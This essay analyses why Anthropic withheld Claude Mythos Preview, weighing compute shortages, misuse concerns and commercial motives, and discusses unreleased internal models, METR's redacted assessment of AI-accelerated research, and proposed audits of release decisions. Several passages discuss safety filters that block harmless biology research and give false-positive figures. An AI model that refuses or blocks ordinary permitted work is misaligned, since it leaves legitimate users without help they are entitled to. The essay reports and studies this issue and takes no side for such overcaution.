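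Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its investors the real reason for Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos was a lack of computing capacity. As Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI had an obvious reason to present the delay as a weakness. But others proposed the same explanation. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* includes it among the theories Business Insider collected, on the grounds that Mythos is huge and expensive to run.

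The price fits this theory. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5 did two months later. OpenAI had nothing better than Opus 4.8 on sale in June, so competition probably didn't force such a large cut. More likely, Anthropic had found a cheaper way to provide the same ability. Still, the preview's price wasn't a normal market price, because only selected partners could buy the model and Anthropic gave them credits to spend on it.

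Those credits, worth up to $100 million, don't rule out a shortage. At more than $100 per million output tokens, they would buy less than a trillion tokens. A million subscribers who each had the model write 100,000 tokens a day would use that many within ten days. So Anthropic could have had plenty of chips for its partners but far too few to serve the public.

Anthropic was probably short of computing capacity in April, since it was still rationing Fable in its subscription plans months later. But a shortage doesn't explain why ordinary companies couldn't buy the model at any price. A developer that was short of chips and unworried about misuse could have sold limited access through its API to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations that secure important software, which makes more sense if it was worried about misuse or wanted to look as if it was.

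Some critics thought the motive was commercial. The investment firm Nazaré Ventures argued in June that Anthropic's desire to protect its position and power explains its safety filters, its restrictions on rivals and its contract terms, while safety explains only the filters (Nazaré Ventures' *AI Waves 13* (2026)). The terms it objects to include a ban on uses that might harm Anthropic's reputation and a requirement that customers pay Anthropic's legal fees. Nazaré has a stake in the debate because it invests in companies that promote more open AI development.

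A desire for power could explain both withholding a model in April and releasing one in June, so neither decision is much evidence of that motive. A company's decisions can also have different motives. It can filter virology requests because it worries about weapons, and write one-sided contracts because its lawyers want to protect it.

Nazaré also points to Anthropic's confidential filing to go public, which came days after a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that the figures Anthropic published soon afterwards about its own use of AI were unaudited. The filing may help explain why Fable came out in June, since revenue appeals to investors. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to withhold the model in April, which meant giving up revenue, unless Anthropic expected the publicity to be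 worth more.

Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he sympathised with people who dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but that after using Fable he could accept that the cautious rollout was justified. He was also struck by how often the company's safety policies were good for its business, which he called "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If he is right, most of Anthropic's decisions will look the same to outsiders whichever motive is stronger.

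On balance, worry about misuse best explains why Anthropic excluded paying customers in April. The shortage of computing capacity probably made that decision much easier, because the company couldn't have sold the model on a large scale anyway.

### Which motive set which limit?

Several motives can favour a limit, but often only one determines how tight it is. Suppose Anthropic trusted 200 organisations with Mythos, had enough chips to serve 5,000 and would have earned the most by selling to 100,000. It would have admitted 200, and more chips would not have changed that. A classifier that made the model safe for everyone would have raised the number to 5,000, and only more chips could then have raised it further.

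Anthropic had both better classifiers and a cheaper model by the June release, so outsiders can't tell which of the two it had been waiting for.

Anthropic has changed the limits on Fable at different times, so their causes are easier to separate. Capacity seems to have been the main influence on the subscription limits, although competition from OpenAI probably affected them in July. Stratechery cites an estimate from the research company SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription provided up to $8,000 worth of Claude tokens.

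Anthropic filters biology and cybersecurity requests mainly because it worries about misuse. Version 5.2 was cheaper and up to 30% faster than 5.1, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026), but Anthropic still blocked most biology research. Mythos costs the same per token as Fable, so Anthropic doesn't charge biologists extra for removing the filter.

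Commercial pressure may still have made the filters cruder at launch, since a company with no rivals or investors might have spent longer improving them. The safeguards aimed at rival AI developers are the hardest to attribute to a single motive.

### Models that only the developer can use

Customers may never have seen some of a developer's best models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic's research was progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October.

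新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which customers could already use, scored 174.5 and 172.5. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year, so Model 4 was roughly seven weeks of progress ahead of Opus 5.5 (4.1 / 29 × 52).

METR published its report on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz says Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and reasonably close to Model 4 in ability. So Anthropic probably still had a model slightly better than the ones it sold.

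Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September, so if Mowshowitz is right, the model reached customers about 6 to 14 weeks later. A developer needs some of that time to test a model, adjust its classifiers and prepare enough hardware, so a gap like this doesn't show that Anthropic was hoarding its best models. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

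Cost may be another innocent reason for withholding a model. According to 新智元, Model 4 used an average of 10 million input tokens and 94,000 output tokens on each coding task in Anthropic's tests. At Fable 5.2's prices, each task would cost about $84, though discounts for cached text could make it far cheaper. A developer may also train a model as an experiment and never intend to sell it.

But keeping a model in-house also has advantages. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5. METR considers such estimates hard to interpret, but even a much smaller gain would be a reason to use scarce chips for research instead of serving customers. Anthropic could also benefit from Mythos Preview without selling it to the public. Tom's Hardware reports that in one internal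 test it made training code run about 52 times faster, compared with about three times faster for Opus 4 a year earlier.

Hoarding would be a better explanation if a company had kept a model internal for months after it passed its safety tests and was cheap enough to sell. There is no public evidence that this happened with any of the three models. In August, Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) drew attention to a model that Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report but that readers couldn't use. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two weeks later, so the public soon got an improved model, whether or not it was related to the one in the report.

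Unreleased models also make it harder to tell who is ahead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford's point that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if you count internal models. Two companies with equally good flagships may have very different internal models, and the company with the better one risks less by delaying a release.

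### What a choice can reveal

In economics, revealed preference means inferring what people value from what they choose, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea, but we can't infer that if the shop had run out of coffee.

If a developer withholds a model it lacked the computing capacity to serve, outsiders can't infer that it gave up revenue for safety. To learn anything from its decision, they need to know how much revenue releasing the model would have brought in.

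Outsiders don't know how much money Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview. To take invented figures, suppose a public release would have earned $500 million in two months, but Anthropic's chips were already busy running Opus, and making room would have lost it $400 million in Opus sales. If withholding the model also brought publicity worth $70 million, Anthropic gave up only $30 million (500 − 400 − 70). The decision would then show that it valued caution at $30 million or more, which is much weaker evidence of concern for safety than giving up $500 million. If the publicity was worth more than $100 million, a company with no interest in safety would have made the same choice.

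Decisions also depend on how risky a developer believes its model is. Suppose two companies would each pay $50 million to avoid a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. One thinks its model has a 3% chance of causing that damage and releases it. The other thinks the chance is 8% and withholds its model. Outsiders could easily conclude that the second company cares more about safety, even though both have the same priorities. A disagreement like this could explain the different decisions about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

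We can learn more from a decision when the developer had a finished product, enough chips and waiting customers. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably closer to this situation than Anthropic's decision in April, because OpenAI had planned to release the model the following month.

### What information would help?

Four kinds of data would make these motives much easier to separate:

| Data | What it would help show | What Anthropic and OpenAI publish |
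|---|---|---|
| Fallback share by profession | Who bears the cost of the filters, and whether they target dangerous work | Anthropic gave an average for all sessions at Fable 5's launch, but no breakdown by profession |
| False-positive rates | How much harmless work a developer blocks for the sake of safety | Anthropic gives changes between versions, but no current overall rate for Fable |
| Computing capacity by model | Whether the developer could have served more customers | Apparently nothing |
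| Decision records checked by auditors | What managers thought the alternatives were and what they would cost | Apparently nothing for any release decision |

The change in blocks between versions is a poor substitute for the actual block rate. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell 55% with Fable 5.2 in early testing in three of Anthropic's products, but that could be a drop from 10% of requests to 4.5%, or from 1% to 0.45%. At 4.5%, the filters would still be a nuisance to many users, while at 0.45% most people would hardly notice them.

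Data on how often requests fall back to another model at different times of day would also be useful. If Anthropic redirected more of the same biology questions from Fable to Opus on busy afternoons, it would probably be using a safety filter to save computing capacity.

Decision records would help the most, because they could show what managers believed before they knew how the public would react. Auditors would need to see the originals, since a company could write a flattering summary afterwards. An outside group can learn a lot from internal evidence, but the public may see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal test scores, data on computing use and about 15 interviews with staff, all provided by Anthropic, though it studied the speed of research, not release decisions. METR says that Anthropic redacted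 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish openly gave two reasons for removing the information. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. Both reasons are plausible, and either would have justified removing much of it.

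The private evidence can also give a different impression from the public version. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate only just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

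The outside auditors promised under the September accord could examine release decisions in the same way, but customers may never see what they find.
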